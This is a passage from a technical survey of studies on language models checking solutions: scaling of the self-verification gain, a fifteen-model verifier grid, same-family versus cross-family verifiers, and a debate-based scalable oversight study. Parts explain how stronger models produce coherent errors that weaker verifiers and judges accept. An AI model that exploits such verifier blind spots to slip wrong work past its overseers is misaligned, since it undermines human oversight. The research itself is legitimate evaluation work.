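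Having less room for improvement only partly explains the smaller gains with strong generators. The 72B verifier recovered about 29% of the possible improvement for the 0.5B generator, 22% for the 7B generator and 12% for its own solutions. If it had judged all three equally well, this share should have risen with the generator's accuracy. By the same rough calculation as before, r fell from 2.6 for the 0.5B generator to 1.4 for the 7B generator and 1.2 for the 72B generator. This supports Song and colleagues' explanation that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. The last figure could also reflect a model's difficulty in spotting its own mistakes, but that can't explain the drop at 7B, where the verifier was judging another model's solutions.

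A strong verifier also cannot make up for a weak generator. Filtering by the 72B model raised the 0.5B generator's accuracy from 26% to 48%, but the 72B model solved 82% of the problems by itself. Filtering by the 0.5B model lowered the 72B generator's accuracy by 3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that some combination of generator and verifier sizes would make the best use of a fixed amount of compute, but they did not search for it because that could require a very large number of experiments.

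### Facts and Sudoku

The relative gap can grow only where checking helps. On the factual questions described earlier, the gain stayed near zero even though accuracy in the Qwen-2 family rose from 6.5% for the smallest model to 41.5% for the largest. Song and colleagues report factual results only for the multiple-choice method, which was erratic on mathematics, so it is unclear whether a model that reasoned first would gain slightly more. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, 2025) later found the same contrast between factual and logical tasks in a different set of models.

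Sudoku should be more favorable to self-verification. Computer scientists believe that, as the grid grows, solving a puzzle takes exponentially longer than checking a solution. Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, where each row, column and quadrant must contain the numbers 1 to 4. The theory has little bearing on a grid this small, but checking a solution is still a simple routine.

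| Qwen-2 model | Puzzles solved before filtering | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.7% | −0.09 |
| 1.5B | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| 7B | 2.1% | −0.07 |
| 72B | 8.8% | 16.99 |

Filtering nearly tripled the 72B model's accuracy, to about 26%, but did not improve the smaller models' accuracy. Not every large model benefited. Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points and Qwen-1.5 72B gained 1.2, while Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B each lost almost a point.

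Song and colleagues suggest that checking a Sudoku still takes some reasoning and planning, and that the models had probably seen plenty of checked mathematics in pre-training but few checked Sudokus. The length of the check may also contribute to the sudden jump, because a small improvement in each step can produce a large improvement in the verdict. A verifier has to inspect four rows, four columns and four quadrants, as well as the original clues. If it checked each of the 12 groups correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would check all of them correctly only 54% of the time. At 99% per group, this rises to 89%.

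A straight line fitted to the three smaller models would have predicted almost no gain at 72B. So the logarithmic trend on mathematics does not hold for all tasks that are easy to check.

### Why repeated self-training runs out

The gain from checking also limits how far a model can improve by training on solutions it has accepted. Song and colleagues repeated this cycle of checking and training with Qwen-1.5 models of 7B to 72B. The gain almost disappeared within two or three rounds on GSM8K and after about four on MATH. With multiple choice, the 7B model's gain vanished after one round.

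Accuracy can be a misleading measure of this process. After the first round, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than their verification gain. Song and colleagues traced the excess to the models having learned to state their final answers in the format the benchmark required. This is one reason they measure the gain from filtering directly instead of comparing a model before and after training.

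After several rounds of training, the 7B model's coverage, meaning its chance of solving a problem within a given number of attempts, rose for few attempts but fell for many. Song and colleagues then repeated the training with two other verifiers. Coverage with many attempts did not fall when they filtered solutions by the true answers, but it fell again when the 72B model did the filtering. The likely cause is that an imperfect verifier accepts some wrong answers and training makes the model more confident in them, so it gradually stops producing the rare correct solutions to those problems.

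Later researchers have tried to describe the process with a formula. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, assume that the difference between a model's ordinary answers and its filtered ones drives improvement, and that using it up slows improvement down. This leads to an exponential decay,

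gap after t rounds = G + δe^(−ct),

where G is the gap that never closes, δ is the part that does, and c sets the speed. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the curve explained more than 90% of the variation over ten rounds in each of four settings.

This formula is better specified than the line in log compute, but it describes one model over time and does not predict how the gap depends on model size. Sun and colleagues also fitted it to the model's confidence in its answers, which the training directly increases, rather than its accuracy. They fitted all ten rounds at once, so the close match does not show that the formula can predict later rounds from early ones.

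Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, found a similar slowdown on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They trained Google's Gemma 3 models to prefer solutions that the same model had judged correct. One round raised the 4B model's accuracy from 31.0% to 40.7%. The second and third rounds raised it only to 43.3% and 44.1%, even with the best of several thresholds each time. One round with true answers reached 46.6%. The 1B model barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%.

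Qi and colleagues infer that a model needs about 30% accuracy before its own verdicts become useful. They base this threshold on very few model sizes, and it does not hold for Sudoku, where the largest Qwen-2 model gained 17 points from a starting accuracy of 9%.

### How the proposed line measures up

Song and colleagues propose a formula, but they did not test it on a held-out model, and a scaling law requires that test. They compared existing models, which differed in training data and methods as well as compute, and they describe their analysis as "primarily observational".

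Song and colleagues plot GSM8K results for only 17 models: seven from Qwen-1.5, four from Qwen-2, and three each from Llama-2 and Yi-1.5. Fitting a separate line to each family takes eight constants for those 17 points. Only Qwen-1.5 has enough sizes for a serious check of the trend's shape. They describe the rise as monotonic, but in this family the relative gap falls from 6.9% at 4B to 5.5% at 7B.

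The curves for the smaller model families do not bend in the same direction. The table uses reasoned scores with a threshold of 8, and model size as a proxy for compute.

| Family | Sizes | Relative gap on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 0.4%, 1.8%, 12.2% |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B, 9B, 34B | 6.6%, 14.3%, 16.7% |
| Qwen-2 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 72B | 1.6%, 10.0%, 13.7%, 14.3% |

For each doubling in size, the Llama-2 line rises more steeply between the two larger models than between the two smaller ones, while the Yi-1.5 and Qwen-2 lines flatten. Raising the threshold to 9 lifts the largest Qwen-2 model from 14.3% to 19.9% and removes much of the flattening. Song and colleagues chose thresholds that worked well on these benchmarks, so the shapes of the lines depend partly on that choice.

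The six smaller Qwen-1.5 models can be used to predict the result for the held-out 72B model. A straight line fitted to them, again with model size in place of compute, rises by about 1.4 points per doubling and predicts a relative gap of 11%, while the reported value is 15%. The prediction is poor, but the smaller models scatter too widely around the line for this miss to rule it out.

Compute also explains little of the difference in relative gap between generations of models. Meta trained Llama-3.1 70B on several times as much text as Llama-2 70B, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 48% to 72%. The relative gap was almost the same, at 12.2% for Llama-2 and 12.7% for Llama-3.1. Song and colleagues allow each family its own slope, which accommodates this result but makes the line less useful for forecasting, because someone planning a new family would first have to measure several of its smaller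 models.

The restriction to base models is a more serious limitation, because people mostly use models that have had further training. Song and colleagues tested three families of such models. The trend disappeared in Qwen-1.5-Chat and Qwen-2.5-Instruct but remained in Llama-2-Chat, where it was based on three models. They had expected noisier results, partly because some developers already include a form of self-improvement in later training. Lu and colleagues found almost no gain from self-verification in newer reasoning models.

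Two studies trained newer Qwen models on their own verdicts and compared sizes. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 4B and 8B all improved on average in mathematics, science and coding, but the improvement did not rise steadily with size. Even the 0.6B model gained 3.2 points in mathematics, so the minimum size for useful self-checking is probably lower than it was for the models Song and colleagues tested. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports larger gains in coverage for the 4B and 8B models than for the smallest ones, whose results were mixed. Both studies measured accuracy after training, which depends on the training method as well as the verifier, and neither refitted the relative gap against pre-training compute.

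*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) did this kind of test for solving problems. It fitted formulas to models trained with less compute and used them to predict how often the model trained with the most compute would solve GSM8K problems. A similar experiment for checking solutions would use one family of base models trained on the same data and leave the largest model out of the fit. It would also need to report true and false positive rates on a fixed set of solutions, so that improvement in the generator alone could not make the curve rise.

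## Fifteen models checking fifteen models: the study by Zhou and colleagues

In a study posted in September 2025 and presented at ICLR in 2026, Zhou and colleagues had fifteen models from several families check one another's solutions, in all 225 combinations, and measured how often verifiers rejected correct solutions and accepted wrong ones. Song and colleagues had varied generators and verifiers separately only within single model families, and had mostly reported the gain from filtering rather than the rates of these two mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers rejected correct solutions more often as problems got harder and accepted wrong ones more often as generators got stronger. A verifier's own ability to solve problems predicted its accuracy well on average, but less well on the hardest and easiest problems.

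### How the grid worked

Fourteen of the models were open ones with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The fifteenth was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The problems came from three areas:

- **Mathematics:** 2,347 problems from eight benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to AIME.
- **Knowledge:** 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, with ten options each.
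- **Language reasoning:** 901 multiple-choice questions, most of them about what follows from a short text and some about graduate-level science.

Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem, and the share that were correct is its pass rate on that problem, p. A model's solving ability is its average p over all problems. A problem's difficulty score is the average p over all models, so a high score means an easy problem.

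Every verifier then judged eight of each generator's solutions to each problem, four correct and four wrong where possible, for a total of about eight million verdicts. Zhou and colleagues summarized these as balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. A verifier that accepts everything scores 50%, as does one that guesses at random.

### Why verifiers reject correct solutions to hard problems

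When Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, the true positive rate rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest. The pattern held across model families and subject areas. The true negative rate showed no clear trend.

Their explanation is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a verifier that gets a hard problem wrong will reject a correct solution. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags match again if Bob picks either of the two balls that share a color, so the probability of a match is 2/6, or 1/3. A 3B generator got this right. GPT-4o, as the verifier, wrote that only one specific ball would make the bags match, calculated a probability of 1/5, and rejected the solution.

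The best evidence for this explanation is that verifiers did worse than chance on the hardest language-reasoning questions. Suppose a verifier solves a question with probability s and accepts a solution only if the two answers agree. Its true positive rate is then s. It accepts a wrong solution only if it makes the same mistake, which happens with probability (1 − s)/(m − 1) if there are m options and all wrong ones are equally tempting. So

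balanced accuracy = ½ × [1 + s − (1 − s)/(m − 1)].

A verifier that always gets the question wrong scores 25% with three options, 44% with ten, and about 50% with open-ended answers. One that guessed its verdicts would score 50% in every case. The low score with three options fits the results of Zhou and colleagues, who saw the effect in language reasoning, which includes questions with three options, but not in the other two areas.

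However, verifiers cannot only be comparing a solution's answer with their own. In mathematics, two models rarely arrive at the same wrong answer by chance, so a verifier that always compared answers would reject nearly every wrong solution. The verifiers accepted many wrong solutions, especially from strong generators.

### Why errors from strong generators get through

Strong generators fail mostly on hard problems, so comparing generators directly would confuse the effect of generator strength with that of problem difficulty. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues measured the true negative rate only on problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. They took one wrong solution per problem from each generator and averaged over eight random selections.

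On these mathematics problems, the Qwen2.5-72B verifier rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. In all three areas, nearly all the verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the generator was stronger. The true positive rate rose slightly with stronger generators and was mostly above 70%. A verifier with a true negative rate of 17% accepts 83% of wrong solutions, so even if it accepted every correct one, it would accept correct solutions only 1.2 times as often as wrong ones.

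(The true positive rates come from a different set of problems, those that every generator had solved at least once. These are probably easier, so the two rates should not be combined into a single estimate of precision.)

According to Zhou and colleagues, the decline occurs because strong generators' errors are coherent. In their example, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random. The probability that the sum is even is 26/36, because both can pick an odd prime (25 of the 36 combinations) or both can pick 2 (one combination). Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then contradicted itself and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both pick 2, reasoned consistently from there, and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution, although it had solved the problem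 correctly when checking Llama-3.1-8B's.

To test this explanation on a larger scale, they had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for obvious faults, such as self-contradictions, basic arithmetic mistakes and missing answers. A verifier may also share a generator's blind spots, particularly when they are the same model, as *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports for questions about medical images.

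Wrong reference answers in the benchmarks could exaggerate the decline, because a strong generator's correct solution would count as an error, and so would the verifier's decision to accept it. But they seem very unlikely to explain the whole drop in the true negative rate from 68% to 17%. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution marked wrong, three-quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would have to be correct.

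### When better models write more convincing mistakes

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, studied the same problem from the reader's side. They asked whether the reasoning a model gives for its answer, which they call the justification, helps a reader tell whether the answer is right. Three small commercial models acted as readers. Each judged every answer twice, once without the justification and once with it.

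Zhou and colleagues sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was correct and whether the reader had judged it correctly without the justification. Their measure, balanced verifiability, is the reader's accuracy with the justification, averaged across the four groups. Random verdicts score 50%. Because each group has equal weight, a reader cannot score well just by trusting a model that is usually right.

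Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table gives the results for MMLU, a broad set of academic questions. The last two columns show how many wrong answers readers caught when they could see the justification.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced verifiability | Caught, of wrong answers missed without the justification | Caught, of wrong answers also caught without it |
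|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56% | 65% | 48% | 84% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62% | 63% | 33% | 66% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 63% | 65% | 32% | 84% |
| Qwen3 | 71% | 64% | 43% | 57% |
| Grok-4 | 72% | 54% | 7% | 20% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77% | 59% | 17% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 56% | 5% | 28% |

With Grok-4, readers accepted about 80% of the wrong answers they had rejected before seeing the justification. Some of this may come from the test's design, because readers could reason before judging an answer without a justification but had to judge a justified answer immediately. The design was the same for all seven models, though, so it does not explain the differences between them.

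The trend is less consistent across the five benchmarks than Zhu and colleagues say. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Llama4-Maverick had 90% accuracy and the highest balanced verifiability, at 83%. Qwen3's was the highest on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Some of the lowest scores also depend on very few errors. For example, Qwen3 was right 98% of the time on MATH500, which leaves about four wrong answers in every 200.

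This evidence is also weaker than the grid's because each model's errors fall on different questions. The accurate models' remaining errors may be hard to catch because the questions are hard, not because the reasoning is convincing. Still, the two studies found a similar tendency using different models and methods.

Adding information from outside the original solution helped readers, but rewriting the justifications in a clearer style did not reliably do so. On mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare each solution with alternatives and rewrite it to point out disagreements, which raised balanced verifiability by 2 to 8 points. Comparing solutions did not work consistently on factual questions, but notes from a stronger model that had checked each claim added 3 to 9 points.

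They also compared their model readers with 19 undergraduates on 40 MATH500 problems and found moderate agreement. The students judged 84% of answers correctly without a justification and 81% with one, but with so few students this difference doesn't mean much.

### A straight line made of different shapes

Across all problems in an area, a verifier's balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with its solving ability, although the fit was looser for language reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty, the relationship took other shapes. The table describes their results for mathematics.

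| Problems | Average pass rate | How balanced accuracy changes with the verifier's solving ability |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | Rises a little, then stays near 65% once the verifier solves 10–20% of them |
| Medium | 40–50% | Rises in a nearly straight line |
| Easy | 80–90% | Rises in a line until the verifier solves about 90%, then much more steeply |

The plateau is surprising if verifiers work by comparing the given answer with their own. On problems with average pass rates of 20% to 30%, Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% and Qwen3-32B about 60%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of roughly 70%. For open-ended answers, the formula above gives 70% and 80% from comparison alone, so Qwen3-32B's greater solving ability did not make its verdicts more accurate. Zhou and colleagues suggest that checking hard problems reliably requires more solving ability than any of their models had. If they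 are right, stronger models should rise above the plateau.

Solving ability does not guarantee accurate verification on easy problems either. On problems with an average pass rate above 90%, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* similarly reports that models are often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same tasks.

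The evidence for these particular shapes is limited. Each curve has only fifteen points, one per verifier, and the study's definition of difficulty restricts where they can fall. On problems with an average pass rate of 10% to 30% across the models, most points are at the low end, so a few strong models determine the plateau. On easy problems, most points are at the high end. The models' pass rates spread widely only on medium problems, and a wide spread tends to produce a higher correlation even if the underlying relationship is the same.

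Zhou and colleagues tested for curvature by comparing a straight line with a flexible local fit. The flexible fit explained 10 to 20 percentage points more of the variation on hard and easy problems, but with only fifteen data points, a flexible curve will usually fit better than a line.

The steep rise on easy problems may partly reflect the choice of scale. A model that improves from 90% to 99% eliminates nine-tenths of its errors, but it gains fewer percentage points than one that improves from 60% to 70%. The rise might look more gradual on a scale based on the odds of solving a problem.

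### Choosing a generator and a verifier

With GPT-4o as a fixed verifier, filtering helped weak and medium generators most. Their errors were easy to catch, and GPT-4o still accepted most of their correct solutions. Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B before filtering and 2.5 points less afterwards, so filtering closed 75.7% of the gap.

This result applies to 181 mathematics problems with average pass rates of 70% to 80%, where the remaining gap is about five problems. Across whole subject areas, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator. The gap would narrow somewhat even if the verifier judged both generators equally well. If it accepted correct solutions three times as often as wrong ones, it would raise a 70% generator to 87.5% and an 80% generator to 92.3%, closing about half of the gap.

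On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B reached 93.8% without a verifier and 95.4% with GPT-4o as its verifier, compared with 95.2% for GPT-4o solving the problems itself. GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens to check a solution and 482 to write one. The reduction in tokens processed is smaller than the difference between these counts, because the 193 tokens cannot include the Qwen3-4B solution that GPT-4o had to read, which averaged 551 tokens.

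Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. GPT-4o's advantage was largest on medium-difficulty problems with weak or medium generators. It was smaller with strong generators, whose errors both verifiers often missed, and on very easy or very hard problems. Where the advantage was smaller, neither verifier helped much, with gains of about 10 points at most.

The convergence at the two extremes is partly arithmetic. With true positive rate t and false positive rate f, the verification gain on a problem is

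p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f),

which approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Take one verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and another that accepts 80% and 50%. Their gains differ by 20 points when the generator is right half the time, but by only 2 points when it is right 95% of the time. A small difference in gain on easy problems therefore does not mean that the two verifiers judge equally well.

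Developers can instead measure balanced accuracy on a sample of problems and choose a generator on that basis. Zhou and colleagues tested this rule on three Gemma generators with Qwen3-32B as the verifier. It selected the 2B generator for easy problems, the 9B one for medium problems and the 27B one for hard problems. On separate test problems, the smaller generators it chose came close to the larger ones' accuracy with less computation.

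### Larger models, reasoning models and other prompts

The main grid contains no reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Zhou and colleagues tested two as verifiers, the "thinking" versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Like the verifiers in the main grid, these models accepted more correct solutions on easier problems and missed more errors when the generator was stronger. But that decline in error detection looks milder than in the main grid, and unlike the other verifiers, the reasoning models caught more errors as problems got easier, so longer reasoning seems to help.

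The effects of difficulty and generator strength also appeared in mathematics with Qwen3-235B, which has over three times as many parameters as the largest open model in the grid. They appeared again when Qwen2.5-72B received either of two other prompts, one of which told it to solve the problem before judging the solution.

The difficulty score depends on reference answers and on the same models under study, so Zhou and colleagues also tried an estimate that needs no reference answers and only one model. They drew eight answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-3B and measured how much the answers disagreed, from 0 if all eight matched to 1 if all were different. The patterns for problem difficulty and for the verifier's solving ability remained with this estimate.

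Newer verifiers may make different mistakes. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to check whether AI agents had completed their tasks correctly. Every model was better at rejecting wrong work (true negative rates of 79% to 96%) than at accepting correct work (true positive rates of 21% to 70%). In Zhou and colleagues' grid, by contrast, accepting wrong solutions was the bigger problem with strong generators. The two results are compatible because writing a checking program is a different task from reading a solution, but the newer one shows that language models are not always lenient verifiers.

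Prompts can also change how strict a verifier is. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small models caught most reasoning errors in proofs when given a varied set of prompts designed for the purpose, but the same prompts led them to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

### What a single curve leaves out

A formula for verification could include the abilities of both the verifier and the generator. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, fitted such a formula to debates in which two models argued opposite sides of a question and a third judged which was right. They gave judges and debaters separate Elo ratings, as in chess, so that a judge rated J is right against debaters rated D with probability 1/(1 + 10^((D − J)/400)). Each rating is a linear function of the model's general ability that can level off at both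 ends. On three of four question sets, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. On the fourth, both were mostly flat. The fits imply that when the debaters are 400 points ahead in general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time, even with the best number of intermediate steps, compared with 50% for a random choice. But this figure is an extrapolation, since the models they tested spanned fewer than 300 points, and each question set had only 20 questions.

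The flat line for debaters is consistent with the decline in error detection in the grid, because in a debate a strong model argues for the right answer as well as the wrong one. The judge therefore receives help that a verifier reading one solution does not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic's arguments significantly improved verdicts in three of five pairings, those in which the critic judged solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims.

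Neither general ability nor average solving ability takes into account how difficult the problems are. If a better verifier gains 10 points of balanced accuracy on medium problems and nothing on the rest, its average gain is 6 points on a benchmark where 60% of the problems are medium, and 2 points on one where 20% are. The slope of a single line therefore depends partly on how the researchers chose the problems. Zhou and colleagues used only 600 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems to reduce the share of easy ones.

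Averaging can be more misleading when trends run in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted multiple-choice questions by difficulty and compared 56 models. As training compute increased, performance on hard questions first fell and then rose. On easy questions it rose, dipped and rose again. The early trends roughly canceled out, so average performance stayed flat until it suddenly improved.

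Wu and Lo then fitted the easy and hard questions separately, using only models from before the sudden improvement, and averaged the two forecasts. On three datasets, this average predicted the improvement better than a single S-shaped curve. But they chose their formulas after seeing the shapes of the curves and identified the turning point by hand, so this was not a true advance forecast. They studied solving, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for verification.

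An average can also hide differences among the wrong solutions to a single problem. A false positive rate of 30% could mean that a verifier accepts each wrong solution 30% of the time, or that it always accepts the same 30% of them. Repeated checks would help in the first case but not in the second. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore gives each wrong solution its own false positive rate and recommends measuring these rates on the generator's errors.

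Difficulty also changes as models improve. The hard problems in the grid were hard for models released up to 2025. Verifiers that can solve nearly all of them could differ widely in verification accuracy on these problems despite having almost the same solving ability, as Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B did on the easiest ones. Extending the curve to newer models would require harder problems and a measure of difficulty that is comparable across the old and new sets.

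## Verifiers from the same and from other model families: the study by Lu and colleagues

A developer can have a model's solution checked by the model itself, another model from the same family, or an unrelated model. Lu and colleagues compared these three choices in late 2025 (the ICLR conference lists a version of their study as *Beyond Solving*). More capable models were better at filtering unrelated models' solutions, but they gained no more than weaker ones from checking their own. Several 2026 studies confirm that models from the same family share more errors than unrelated models do, but the difference is often small, and a verifier's accuracy can matter more than its family.

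### Thirty-seven models and nine tasks

The study covers 16 base models and 21 models with further training, all open models from 2024 and 2025 with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It groups them into four families, Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on solutions written by its large reasoning model, R1. The study therefore counts pairing one of them with a Qwen2.5 model as cross-family verification, although the two have closely related backbones.

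Six of the nine tasks are existing benchmarks:

- GSM8K
- 963 AIME problems from 1983 to 2025
- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions
- the science and technology questions from MMLU
- the social science questions from MMLU
- CSQA, a test of everyday knowledge

Lu and colleagues generated 1,000 problems for each of the other three tasks. In the first, the generator must fill in 12 empty cells in a 9-by-9 Sudoku. In the second, it must multiply two 4-by-4 matrices. In the third, 3SAT, it must assign true or false to up to eight variables so that every clause of a logical formula holds.

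All the verifiers were generative, with a prompt that cast the model as a teacher marking a student's answer.

### How pooling can overstate the gain

Lu and colleagues measure verifier gain, which they define as the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy. They prefer it to the verifier's accuracy because a verifier that accepts everything from a usually correct generator is accurate but doesn't improve on the generator's accuracy.

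Lu and colleagues tested the measure by running rejection sampling with 144 generator-verifier pairs and up to ten attempts per problem. The measure strongly predicted the actual gains. This supports using it to rank pairs, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the gains, because a measure that predicted twice the actual gain for every pair would rank them just as well.

The size is in doubt because the paper's appendix defines precision over all solutions to all problems in a dataset at once, while rejection sampling works on one problem at a time. Pooling the problems can give very different results from treating each one separately.

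The measure can show a large gain even when resampling doesn't improve accuracy. In a dataset of two problems, a generator might be right 90% of the time on the first and 10% on the second, for an overall accuracy of 50%. If the verifier accepts every solution to the first problem and none to the second, 90% of the solutions it accepts are correct, so the measure shows a gain of 40 points. Pooled across both problems, the verifier's true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 10%, which looks excellent. But accuracy with resampling is still 50%. On the first problem, the verifier accepts the first attempt, which is right 90% of the time. On the second, it rejects all ten attempts, and submitting one of them anyway is right 10% of the time.

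This verifier has learned to recognize easy problems, which would help a developer decide when to withhold an answer, but it can't distinguish right from wrong solutions to the same problem.

Pooling also overstates the gain from a more ordinary verifier. Suppose it accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones on both problems. Pooled precision is 67%, a gain of 17 points. Within the problems, filtering raises accuracy from 90% to 95% and from 10% to 18%, an average gain of about 6.5 points. If a better-than-chance verifier has the same error rates on every problem, the pooled gain is at least as large as the average gain within problems, and it is larger whenever the problems differ in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers are more likely to accept correct solutions when the problem is easy, which suggests that pooling overstates the gain further. Their method and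 that of Song and colleagues avoid this by calculating precision for each problem before averaging.

Verifier errors cluster by problem in practice. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined automatic answer checkers like those used in reinforcement learning, on solutions by a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model. A checker's errors on different solutions to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. Eight solutions to a problem therefore gave about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. Errors clustered most for answers with a complicated form, such as fractions and intervals, and hardly at all for simple formatting differences.

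### What improves with the verifier and what does not

Lu and colleagues plotted each verifier's results against its own ability to solve problems, which generally rises with size. Better solvers judged more accurately in all three settings and rejected fewer correct solutions. But when they judged their own solutions or those of a model from the same family, they often accepted more of the wrong ones. As a result, the gain from self-verification did not grow with solving ability, while the gain from checking unrelated models' solutions did.

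Part of this contrast comes from how the comparison is set up. Strong and weak verifiers check solutions from broadly similar sets of generators in cross-family verification, but in self-verification a stronger verifier always checks solutions from a stronger generator, which leaves less to gain. Self-verification gains could therefore stay flat even if models were getting better at judging.

The rise in false acceptances is harder to explain by arithmetic, because the false positive rate depends on the kind of errors a generator makes, not on their number. In the fifteen-model grid, strong generators made errors that were harder to catch, and a Qwen3 model checking a sibling is checking a stronger generator than a Llama3 model checking a sibling. To isolate the effect of family, an experiment would have to hold the generator fixed and compare a sibling with an unrelated verifier of equal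 solving ability.

### Why models accept their own mistakes

Lu and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that verifiers favor solutions resembling their own. To test this, they took the three smallest post-trained models from each of the four families, which gave 24 pairs within a family and 108 pairs across families. They used an embedding model to turn each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the similarity of two models as the average closeness of their lists over all problems.

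The more similar the generator and verifier were, the more wrong solutions the verifier accepted, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell significantly as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear pattern.

Two models that reason at length, or that are equally capable, probably write similar solutions whether or not they are related, so similarity of meaning may be a proxy for these traits. Lu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a second measure, the probability that the verifier would have assigned to the generator's text. They subtracted each generator's average because some models write more predictably than others. As similarity rose, false acceptances again increased and the gain across families again fell.

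Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that meaning is what matters. They collected answers by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' answers compress together, after allowing for length and character frequencies. Pairs whose answers shared less structure were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the average correlation was modest (−0.22). With this measure held fixed, difference in meaning no longer predicted fewer shared errors. The models did not check each other's work, so the result does not directly contradict the one on verification.

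The second explanation is reasoning training. Lu and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Training raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In self-verification, the trained models rejected fewer correct solutions but accepted more wrong ones, and the gain from verification fell. The gain rose substantially in cross-family verification, especially for Qwen3.

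The two results are consistent if training improves the verifier but also changes the solutions it checks. In self-verification, training changes both the generator and the verifier, whereas in cross-family verification the solutions come from other models. Cross-family performance is therefore the better test of verification ability, and it improved.

The third explanation is that some models already check their work while solving, which leaves few mistakes they can recognize when they verify the finished solution. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me verify" and "I missed", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama3's and Qwen2.5's. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were also the families that gained least from self-verification.

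An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model makes 40 errors in 100 solutions. Thirty are slips, 80% of which it would detect on rereading, and ten are misconceptions that it never detects. If it accepts all its correct solutions, it wrongly accepts 16 of the 40 errors, and filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 79%. Now suppose it learns to correct slips as it writes, so that only six remain. Even if it would still detect 80% of these, it accepts about 11 of the remaining 16 errors. Its false positive rate has risen from 40% to 70% and the gain from filtering has fallen from 19 points to 4, although it detects each type of error at the same rate as before. An unrelated verifier could do better because it may not share the misconceptions.

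The evidence for this third explanation is a comparison of four model families that differ in many other ways. Searching for phrases also can't distinguish a real check from a habit of writing "wait". And Qwen2.5 lost self-verification gain after training even though it almost never checked itself spontaneously, so something else must contribute.

### Whether this contradicts the rising relative gap

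The flat self-verification gains that Lu and colleagues report seem compatible with the results of Song and colleagues. Both studies measured the absolute gain, and Song and colleagues found no rising trend in it either. They did find a rising relative gap in older base models, but that trend did not hold in two of the three post-trained families they tried.

The newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek models corrected almost none of their own errors, whereas the older trend implied that they would correct a growing share. The trend may still hold for newer base models, because post-training appears to break it.

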